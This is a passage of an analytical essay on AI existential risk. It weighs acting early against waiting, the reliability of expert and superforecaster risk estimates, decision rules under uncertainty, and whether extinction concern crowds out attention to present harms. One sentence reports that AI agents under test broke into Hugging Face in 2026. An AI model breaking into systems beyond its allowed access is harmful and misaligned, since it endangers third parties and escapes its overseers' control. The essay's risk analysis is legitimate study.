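He imagines a government that can stop a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, acting immediately has an expected net benefit of $500 million. But the government could wait ten years and act only if the figure is $30. This would save $1.330 billion in expected costs and add $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting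 is better by $87 million.

This calculation assumes that 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 per cent disappears, the damage lasts longer, and the expected damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion. That change of one percentage point is enough to reverse the decision, making acting now better by $162 million.

Pindyck also finds that more uncertainty about the damage makes waiting more attractive. If the future damage will be either nothing or $40 a ton, the average is still $20, but waiting is better by $506 million at the original rate of decay, because the government may discover that the pollution has become harmless. This doesn't apply to every danger, because the government in his example can still act after ten years if the news is bad. If the bad news might be a catastrophe in year six, it could come too late for the government to act on it.

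Repealing a ban on a useful technology may not undo the harm it caused. If the ban delayed a medical treatment, repeal won't bring back the people who died waiting. If the Byzantines had banned gunpowder, they might have been conquered before they could repeal the ban. The risk of irreversible harm can therefore be a reason to act early or a reason to wait. The choice depends on how much each mistake would permanently destroy, and whether anyone will learn enough in time to avoid it.

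### Some kinds of work are better done early

People can also start early on one kind of work and leave another until later. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) begins with the case for delay, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that a different risk was more important or that others would have done the same work anyway. She would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed.

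But Ord thinks several kinds of work are worth more when done early. If a whole movement is working on the wrong problem, every year it takes to find out wastes more effort. Education is another example, since a person who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50. Recruitment may be the most valuable, because new recruits can recruit others. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warns that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

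Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people in the final year won't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure about this reason for starting early. The examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most, which would hardly justify starting decades ahead.

He guesses that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He makes an exception for specialist research that helps people judge whether a danger is credible or persuades other academics to take it seriously. A movement that stayed completely abstract would also struggle to keep its supporters.

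This advice depends on having time. Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was roughly 25 to 35 years away. A group that planned to recruit for ten years before starting any research would have done none if the danger came in the eighth. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work that accounts for this uncertainty.

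### Preparing for an early danger

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to do more direct work now. Only people alive today can prepare for a danger that arrives in ten years, while many more can work on one that arrives in fifty. So if the danger comes early, each person's work will be a larger share of the total and probably more useful.

He compares two cases: roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon"), or it arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). When nobody has much idea how hard a problem is, he assumes that every doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One extra year of research then helps ten times as much on a problem that will get 100 years of research as on one that will get 1,000. The relative value of extra work on the two cases is

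(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of the case, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total amount of work it will ever receive.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute in Oxford to estimate these ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. On these figures, extra work on the early case is about three times as valuable, even though that case is less than a quarter as likely.

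This assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1 per cent now keeps it 1 per cent higher from then on. The benefit of a 1 per cent increase then doesn't depend on when the danger arrives. The value of working on each case depends instead on how likely it is and how much work people have already done on it, because a new contribution is a larger percentage of a small total. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

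Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two, and concludes that neither case is more important by several orders of magnitude. But the estimates are very uncertain, because only five people answered most of the questions and they disagreed widely. Combining the lowest answers in the direct-work calculation gives 0.12 instead of 3.3, and combining the highest gives 153. He also warns that the results could change substantially if the benefits of extra work diminish at a different rate.

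People may also neglect early dangers for a social reason. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening soon, the people who prepare for it will probably look foolish afterwards, and it may then seem obvious that the chance was always close to zero. Cotton-Barratt suspects this discourages people from doing worthwhile work. He also accepts that people who appear too confident that the danger is near may make it harder to get attention for the more likely case in which it comes later.

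### Hanson's case for saving

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) would postpone most of this work. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he argues that people have usually needed detailed knowledge of a system to control it, and that we don't yet know much about how AIs will do the tasks where losing control would matter. He also argues that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his comparison with people in 1500, who could do little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations. This is close to the gunpowder parable, in which Dionysus thought the committee could do nothing useful. On Hanson's view, its founders could also have saved their money to spend on analysis later.

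Saving money for later research has a large advantage when the danger is far off. Suppose Ord is right that specific research is worth ten times as much later, and that invested money doubles in the meantime, as he thinks it could over two or three decades. The saved money would then buy research worth 20 times as much. Ignoring diminishing returns, saving would be better even if there were a 90 per cent chance that the danger came first.

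But the savings are useful only if people still have time to respond once they understand the danger. Hanson doubts that AI will suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful, so he can expect them to have that time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* calls this a "huge crux". If a harmless system could become uncontrollable within days, nobody would have time to spend the money.

Hanson has also written that this sudden jump is still the main reason to worry about AI now. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* disputes this and gives several other reasons, any one of which might be enough. Some researchers who think a sudden jump is unlikely still consider the work urgent. One possible reason is that the warning signs Hanson would wait for have already appeared.

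Money saved for later can also disappear. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models when donors should pay for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and concludes that they should probably be spending more now. It names the FTX Foundation as one of the organisations with an important role. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

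### A worked example

Suppose people can make only one serious attempt to prevent a disaster. If they make it now, it has a 20 per cent chance of success. If they wait until they understand the problem, it has a 60 per cent chance, but there is a chance q that the disaster comes first. Waiting therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − q), which is higher than the 20 per cent chance from acting now whenever q is below two thirds.

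Now suppose that some cheap groundwork, such as training a few specialists and working out what to measure, raises the later attempt's chance of success to 80 per cent.

| Chance that the disaster comes first | Act now | Wait | Do groundwork, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 54 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 20 per cent | 42 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
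| 70 per cent | 20 per cent | 18 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 20 per cent | 6 per cent | 8 per cent |

If the chance that the disaster comes first is 30 per cent, the groundwork raises the chance of success from 42 to 56 per cent. It also makes waiting reasonable in some cases where it would otherwise be a mistake. With groundwork, waiting is better unless the chance that the disaster comes first is above 75 per cent.

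The argument for waiting depends heavily on the limit of one attempt. If people could try now and, after a failure, try again later, their chance of success at q = 30 per cent would be 20 per cent plus 80 per cent of 42 per cent, or about 54 per cent. If they also learned from the failure everything they would have learned from the groundwork, it would be about 65 per cent. So anyone who can make both attempts should do so. The argument for waiting applies to people whose resources are scarce, or whose first attempt would itself do damage.

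Groundwork can also be worthwhile when the danger probably isn't real. Suppose the chance that it's real is only 10 per cent, and that the disaster would cost 1,000 units, a full attempt to prevent it 100 and the groundwork 1. A full attempt now would cost 100 but reduce the expected loss by only 20. The groundwork would cost 1 and reduce the expected loss by 14, because it adds 14 percentage points to the chance of success if the danger is real. This assumes that people will make the full attempt later if they learn that the danger is real.

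### Agreeing on the signs

People who wait may never make the later attempt. In the example with groundwork and a 30 per cent chance that the disaster comes first, waiting succeeds 56 per cent of the time if people always act once the danger is clear, but 28 per cent of the time if they act only half the time. If the chance that they act is below about 36 per cent, acting at the start is more likely to succeed, even with poor understanding.

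One reason to agree in advance on which signs will trigger a larger programme, and on who will pay for it, is that once a sign appears, people who would lose money by responding have a strong incentive to explain it away. A sceptic can commit fairly easily beforehand because he doesn't expect to have to keep the promise. He and someone who is very worried can disagree about how likely the danger is, as long as they agree on what would change the sceptic's mind.

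The warning sign also has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose the Byzantines had promised to hire more soldiers as soon as someone built a gun that could break their walls. The test of Orban's gun would have given them about three months before the siege began in April 1453. If they had instead promised to act when a gunfounder who could cast such guns appeared, they would have had more than a year, because Orban came to them first.

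That earlier sign would have been less reliable, since many founders make boasts they can't live up to. But a sign can be wrong quite often and still be worth using. In the example, a full attempt costs 100 and, after groundwork, has an 80 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000. If four in five alarms are false, people spend an average of 500 for every real danger and prevent an expected loss of 800. If nine in ten are false, they spend 1,000 to prevent the same expected loss of 800, and would do better to wait for a clearer sign.

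## How should a chance that nobody can measure be weighed?

To decide whether an alarm was reliable enough to act on, the Byzantines would have needed to know how often such alarms were false. They might have had some idea of how often gunfounders' boasts were empty. But nobody has a record of superexplosions, so people have to estimate the probability some other way, and those who distrust the estimate have to decide without it.

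### Where the numbers come from

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. When there are too few cases to count, a good model can sometimes provide the estimate instead. Narayanan and Kapoor again use asteroids as their example in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them judge how large an impact would ruin harvests around the world.

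People have modelled AI catastrophe too, often by splitting it into steps, guessing the chance of each and multiplying. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the guesses are uncertain by orders of magnitude. As in the earlier example of a risk that is either zero or 20 per cent, the average can still be the right figure for someone who has to decide today, even though it comes almost entirely from the high guesses.

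Most of the figures that people quote for the risk from AI are opinions, which many call their "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate it, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 per cent for an audience at Harvard who answered a similar question before a discussion of the subject. People who go to an event about extinction aren't typical of the public, and researchers who answer a survey about it may not be typical of researchers.

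The word "catastrophe" causes similar trouble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who each rated the kinds of AI risk they knew about. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation was enough to count as a catastrophe. Other forecasters reserve the word for the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many deaths. A summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports that for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent if things go on as usual, which sounds far more alarming than the survey of researchers.

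Better procedures can remove some of the noise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts one in which each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses its largest disagreements, everyone estimates again, and the organisers combine the second set of estimates. This catches misunderstandings and reduces overconfidence, but adds no new observations. Because experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers have begun to ask language models for estimates instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls early results promising but says that researchers still need to show that such estimates are accurate.

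### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most elaborate attempt to get better numbers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Because they couldn't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

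The table gives the median forecasts for the years up to 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The last row comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and the experts in it are AI experts.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe from any cause** | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
| **Human extinction from any cause** | 6 per cent | 1 per cent |
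| **Human extinction caused by AI** | 3 per cent | 0.38 per cent |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, and months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that they are right, especially on questions where they can't be proved wrong for a long time. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

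The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent among people asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million among people asked for odds ("1 in so many"). The two versions also gave different examples, so the switch to odds may not explain the whole difference. Experts and superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities and would probably be less affected, but nobody knows how much less.

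By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI's progress on three sets of test questions and how soon it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, experts had given these outcomes a 24.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. But both groups had overestimated progress in green technology, and they were about equally accurate over all the questions checked. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

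The experts had been less wrong about AI, but the tournament gives little reason to trust them more about extinction. People who did well on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts on AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a disaster by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

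On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress or more harm from AI than the experts do. They expect that by 2028 AI will manage most software tasks that take an expert eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They also give a 70 per cent chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 per cent from the experts and 35 per cent from the public. The superforecasters may still disagree with the experts about extinction, because someone can easily expect an event that kills 50 people without expecting one that kills everyone.

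### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers when they decide what to do about extinction from AI. They argue that extinction from AI has no useful reference class. Animals have gone extinct and the Industrial Revolution transformed the world, but neither helps us estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. We also have no theory for calculating the risk from AI, as we can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids. When the tournament's forecasters explained their estimates, they mostly speculated as anyone might, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

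A forecaster with a good record can sometimes ask people to trust a number without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for very unlikely events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even when the truth is one in a million. She exaggerates some risks ten-thousandfold, but such events are a small part of what she forecasts, and each lowers her accuracy only slightly. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster is better. Underestimating a risk is much easier to detect, because this method gives an infinite penalty to someone who says zero and is wrong. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose a number at the high end of her range.

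They also suspect that these forecasts skew high, because people who think AI will be extremely powerful are more likely to study it. And the numbers can confuse officials. Lina Khan, for example, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent.

Their objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and a forecasting panel's guess of 3 per cent isn't one. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would still be useful if the risk turned out to be negligible. They therefore reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

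One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader was happy with policies that help if the risk is negligible but thought they should also help if it is high. I think this is right, but it makes the advice much harder to follow, because a policy modest enough to be justified if the risk is negligible may be too weak if it is high.

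Another reader noticed a problem with asking people for their p(doom). Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no comparable baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and companies try to make it controllable simply to sell it. A low p(doom) is a reason to spend less on prevention only if the person giving it thinks the danger is unreal, and they may instead think it is real but expect people to work hard enough to prevent it.

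Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, defends forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that officials who debate these dangers already rely on forecasts, their own or other people's, even if they don't state them. He claims little for the tournament method, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which he wrote with Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, had already called tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is so slow. But a government that refuses to consider any number still has to decide how much to spend, and spending nothing makes sense only if the chance is low enough.

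A doctoral student whom the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter proposes first working out how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a precaution. That threshold depends on the decision. People in policy debates mostly care about p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, because a higher figure would make them accept larger sacrifices. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 0.5 per cent, nobody needs to settle whether it is 3 per cent or 20.

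A more recent criticism came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Two writers for the Breakthrough Journal, who have long criticised apocalyptic claims about the environment, are sceptical of talk about p(doom) but think AI brings real dangers. They want people to examine each way a disaster could happen and the assumptions behind it. They usually find that new risks resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than either alarmists or their critics suppose.

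They also think extinction is the wrong test. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out AI causing human extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, so nobody would want a safety programme to ignore it.

Examining the pathways to harm helps people choose precautions, since guarding a laboratory doesn't protect a power grid. But they still have to judge how likely each pathway is, and they will miss any that nobody has thought of. Castle Bravo's designers would have left out the lithium-7 reaction that made the explosion much larger than they predicted.

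### Price's low bar

Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" but says it would be unwise to dismiss people's fears completely. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price gives a reason someone might hold both views. He argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

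Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. The night before the launch they argued for a delay, and their managers at first agreed. NASA officials objected, one of them saying he was "appalled", and the managers gave way. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

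AI could kill everyone alive. Price suggests commercial flying as a rough guide to how safe AI should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every ten million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk of extinction should be lower than that. So people who want to set the danger aside need to be extremely sure they are right, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* or even the sceptical experts have allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

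Price considers the objection that the *Challenger* engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't. He replies that the difference is one of degree, since nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough estimates. This is fair, but the *Challenger* case is easier than the AI case because engineers had already found damaged seals after earlier flights. They were extrapolating from a mechanism they had seen, so the risk was not speculative in the sense used here.

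Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about which side of the argument should carry more of the burden of proof. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which emergency rooms and criminal courts both accept many smaller mistakes to avoid a more harmful one. Emergency room doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so that they don't miss a real heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting someone innocent. Price reasons about AI as a doctor would, while Narayanan and Kapoor reason more like a judge in a criminal trial because they are thinking about laws that restrict people's freedom.

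I think each is right about a different kind of response. A small chance of danger can justify paying researchers to study it, just as a small chance of disease can justify testing a patient. A worldwide ban on a useful technology needs a stronger case, because it would do a great deal of damage if the danger weren't real. Price's principle helps people decide which risks to take seriously, and most of the dispute about priorities is over what to do after that.

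### One budget, several rules

Suppose the emperor in Constantinople can afford only one of two projects. He can strengthen the walls, which would halve the deaths from an attack that has a 90 per cent chance of happening and would otherwise kill 10,000 people. Or he can fund the Gunpowder Safety Committee, which has a one in ten chance of preventing a superexplosion that would kill ten million. Nobody knows p, the chance that the superexplosion is coming. The one in ten figure is generous, since the committee has no chance of success in the parable.

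| Decision rule | Choice | Does it use p? |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected value** | The walls if p is below 0.45 per cent, the committee if it is above | Yes |
| **Maximin** | The walls | No |
| **Minimax regret** | The committee | No |
| **Ignore small chances** | The walls if p is below the threshold | Yes, roughly |
| **Precautionary principle** | Depends on the version | Rarely in so many words |
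| **Split the budget** | Some of each | Only to set the shares |

The walls save 5,000 people if the attack comes, or 4,500 in expectation. The committee saves an expected one million people times p, the chance of a superexplosion. The two options save equal numbers when p is 0.45 per cent, or about 1 in 220. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI were the chance of a superexplosion, the committee would save 3,800 people in expectation and the emperor should build the walls. At the AI experts' 3 per cent, it would save 30,000 and he should fund the committee, even though the experts also think the danger is unlikely.

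To use expected value, the emperor needs a usable estimate of p, and he must treat a one in a hundred chance of saving 100 people as exactly as good as saving one person for certain. If he is unsure about p, only the average of the possible values matters. Suppose three advisers put it at zero, 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent, and he trusts them equally. The average is 1.7 per cent, so the committee gets everything, although two of the three advisers would have built the walls.

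Under maximin, the emperor should make the worst possible outcome as good as he can. If he builds the walls, the worst case is an attack and a superexplosion, which together kill 10,005,000 people. If he funds the committee, the worst case is the same two disasters and a committee that fails, which kills 10,010,000. He therefore builds the walls, which save 5,000 people in a case where ten million die either way. The result changes if he accepts the committee's one in ten chance of success as a known fact and compares expected deaths in the worst case. Funding the committee then reduces them to 9,010,000, so he should choose it instead. Maximin rests on the assumption that chances are either unknowable or irrelevant, so its recommendation depends heavily on which chances he claims to know.

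Minimax regret compares each choice with the one he would have made if he had known the future. If he builds the walls and a superexplosion comes that the committee would have stopped, he loses 9,995,000 more people than he needed to. If he funds the committee and it achieves nothing, the most he can regret is the 5,000 people the walls would have saved. So he funds the committee, whether p is one in ten or one in a trillion. Using this rule means putting more weight on avoiding a terrible mistake than on how likely the mistake is. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster and a remedy that might work can therefore use the rule to take over the budget.

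A rule that ignores chances below some threshold prevents this. If the threshold is 1 per cent and p is 0.8 per cent, the emperor builds the walls, although the committee would save 8,000 people in expectation. The rule assumes that there is a sensible threshold and a natural way to count dangers. If ten different mechanisms each had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a superexplosion, the emperor would ignore all ten, though their combined chance is about 2 per cent.

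Many people seem to reason a little like this. *How important is the end of humanity?* (Coleman and Caviola, 2023) reports six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent. Participants wanted much more effort to prevent extinction, but thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing it became the highest priority. Someone who only multiplied deaths by probabilities would have put it first at a far lower figure. The participants may have been discounting a speculative danger, or they may have thought, as in the justice argument, that society owes something to people it could help now.

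The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under this weak version, the emperor in Constantinople could not reject the committee merely because nobody understands superexplosions, but he would still need some idea of p to judge whether a measure was cost-effective. A strong version would forbid gunpowder until someone proved it safe. This assumes that doing without gunpowder is safe, which it would not have been for the Byzantines. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions forbid everything, including the precautions they require.

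The emperor could also split the money between the two projects. This can beat funding the better project alone only if half the money does more than half the good, as it usually does. Suppose half the money achieves 70 per cent of each project's benefit. Splitting then saves the most lives in expectation whenever p is between about 0.19 and 1.05 per cent, a range that covers quite a lot of disagreement about p.

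Some people would split the budget in proportion to how much they trust each view, even without diminishing returns. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, called its version of this approach "worldview diversification". Each of the three advisers above would direct a third of the money, so the committee would get a third instead of everything. This assumes that fairness between views matters more than how much is at stake under each one. It also gives people a reason to argue about what counts as a separate view, since someone who can pass off one opinion as two gets twice the share.

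I would use expected value for the emperor's choice if he were at all confident that p was well above or well below 0.45 per cent. If his plausible range for p ran from far below that to far above it, I would split the money. Rules that ignore p are worse than a rough guess, because they give the same answer whether a danger is probably coming or almost certainly isn't.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

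Expected value also gives questionable answers when the chance is tiny and the stakes are vast. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to return the next day and use magic to give him an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, as long as it isn't zero, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to give the deal a positive expected value. If the chance is one in a trillion, a reward worth a thousand trillion wallets is enough.

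Pascal could answer that the larger the promise, the less he believes it. If every doubling of the reward more than halves its chance of being real, raising the offer doesn't help the mugger. This is a reasonable way to treat a stranger's promises, but it helps less with the argument from size, where the enormous number comes from counting stars and years rather than from someone trying to get money.

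Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain modest good if the outcome is good enough. Most people take this as a sign that a theory has gone wrong. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that rejecting it is worse. One way to reject it is to count each extra life for less as the total number of lives grows, so that no outcome is good enough to make up for a minute probability. But then the importance of saving a city today would depend on how many people lived in the ancient world, or live on planets we will never reach. That seems absurd, since nothing the rescuers do affects those people.

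Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved a related result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A simple version begins with a project that is certain to save 1,000 lives. Someone offers to swap it for one that has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000, and each later offer also multiplies the lives by ten and the chance by 0.99. Every swap looks like a good trade, since it gives up a hundredth of the chance to save ten times as many lives. But after 1,000 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and after 2,000 it is about 1 in 540 million.

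There are only three ways to respond. A person can accept every swap and so trade the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for almost no chance of saving anyone, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. She can refuse at some point, which they call timid, because she turns down an enormously greater benefit to avoid a very slight increase in the risk of getting nothing. Or she can say that each project is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. Then "better than" no longer ranks her options, so she can't use it to pick the best one.

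The threshold rule is timid. If the emperor ignores chances below one in a million, a danger just above that line may justify spending his whole treasury, while one just below it justifies spending nothing, even if it would kill a thousand times as many people. I think this is less bad than recklessness, but Beckstead and Thomas's proof means that anyone who mocks longtermists for fanaticism has to accept one of the other two flaws.

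It is less clear how often people who worry about AI need to be fanatics. Price says the objection hardly applies, because people's estimates of the chance of disaster from AI are far from tiny. But he relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The sceptics in the 2023 project put the chance at 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 830, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. If the true figure is one in a billion, Price's reply fails and the case for action depends on accepting that very small chances of very large losses can justify it.

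Even when a danger has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, each individual may have only a tiny chance of preventing it. Suppose that a million people work to prevent a catastrophe and that each lowers its probability by one in a hundred million. Any one of them could object that this is Pascal's mugging, because her career will almost certainly make no difference. But together they lower the probability by one percentage point, and a government that employed them all would be making an ordinary decision about a substantial risk.

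## Does concern about one kind of risk crowd out the other?

If work on near-term risks and work on long-term risks are funded from separate sources, much of the disagreement over which should come first disappears. The emperor had to choose between the walls and the Gunpowder Safety Committee because one treasury paid for both. If a Venetian merchant who would never have paid for the walls had offered to fund the committee, the emperor could have accepted and still built the walls.

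Two concerns are substitutes if more attention to one reduces attention to the other, and complements if it increases attention to the other. People who call talk of extinction a distraction are claiming that concern about extinction and concern about present harms are substitutes. The claim matters most to people who think both dangers are real. Someone who regards extinction from AI as a fantasy will think any effort spent on it is wasted, even if it takes nothing from work on present harms, while someone who expects extinction within ten years will accept a lot of crowding out.

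### Alexander's test cases

Alexander addressed this question a day after his reply to Acemoglu, in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* Some readers had defended Acemoglu by supposing that the public's interest in AI is limited, so that interest in superintelligence leaves less for unemployment or autonomous weapons.

Alexander tried the same reasoning on other subjects. Nobody argues that we should worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality. The two concerns reinforce each other, because a person who learns of one abuse finds the other easier to believe. He also had not heard anyone say that we should worry about smaller wars, such as the one then going on in Ethiopia, instead of nuclear war. That case closely resembles the one about AI, because it compares a huge possible disaster with a smaller one already happening.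 He suggested it would be odd if near-term and long-term AI risk were the only two concerns that competed with each other.

Nordmann made the same complaint about nanotechnology, and Baltimore thought that fear of engineered germs drew attention away from natural ones. People may also keep quiet about real trade-offs. Alexander himself suspects that campaigners have an unspoken agreement not to attack one another's causes, and break it only when they consider the other cause worthless.

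Both sides can also be right about the same facts. Suppose newspapers run 100 articles a month about AI, 80 of them on present harms. A warning of extinction then doubles the total to 200, with 90 on present harms, and the extra articles displace news about subjects other than AI. A critic of the warning can say that the share of AI articles on present harms fell from 80 to 45 per cent, and a defender can say that their number rose by ten.

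The answer may also depend on the resource. A reader can worry about both kinds of risk, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice, most researchers have time for only one speciality, and a parliament sits for a limited number of days.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individual readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

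One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

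| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability, 1 to 5** | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| **AI's capability, 1 to 10** | | | +0.14 |
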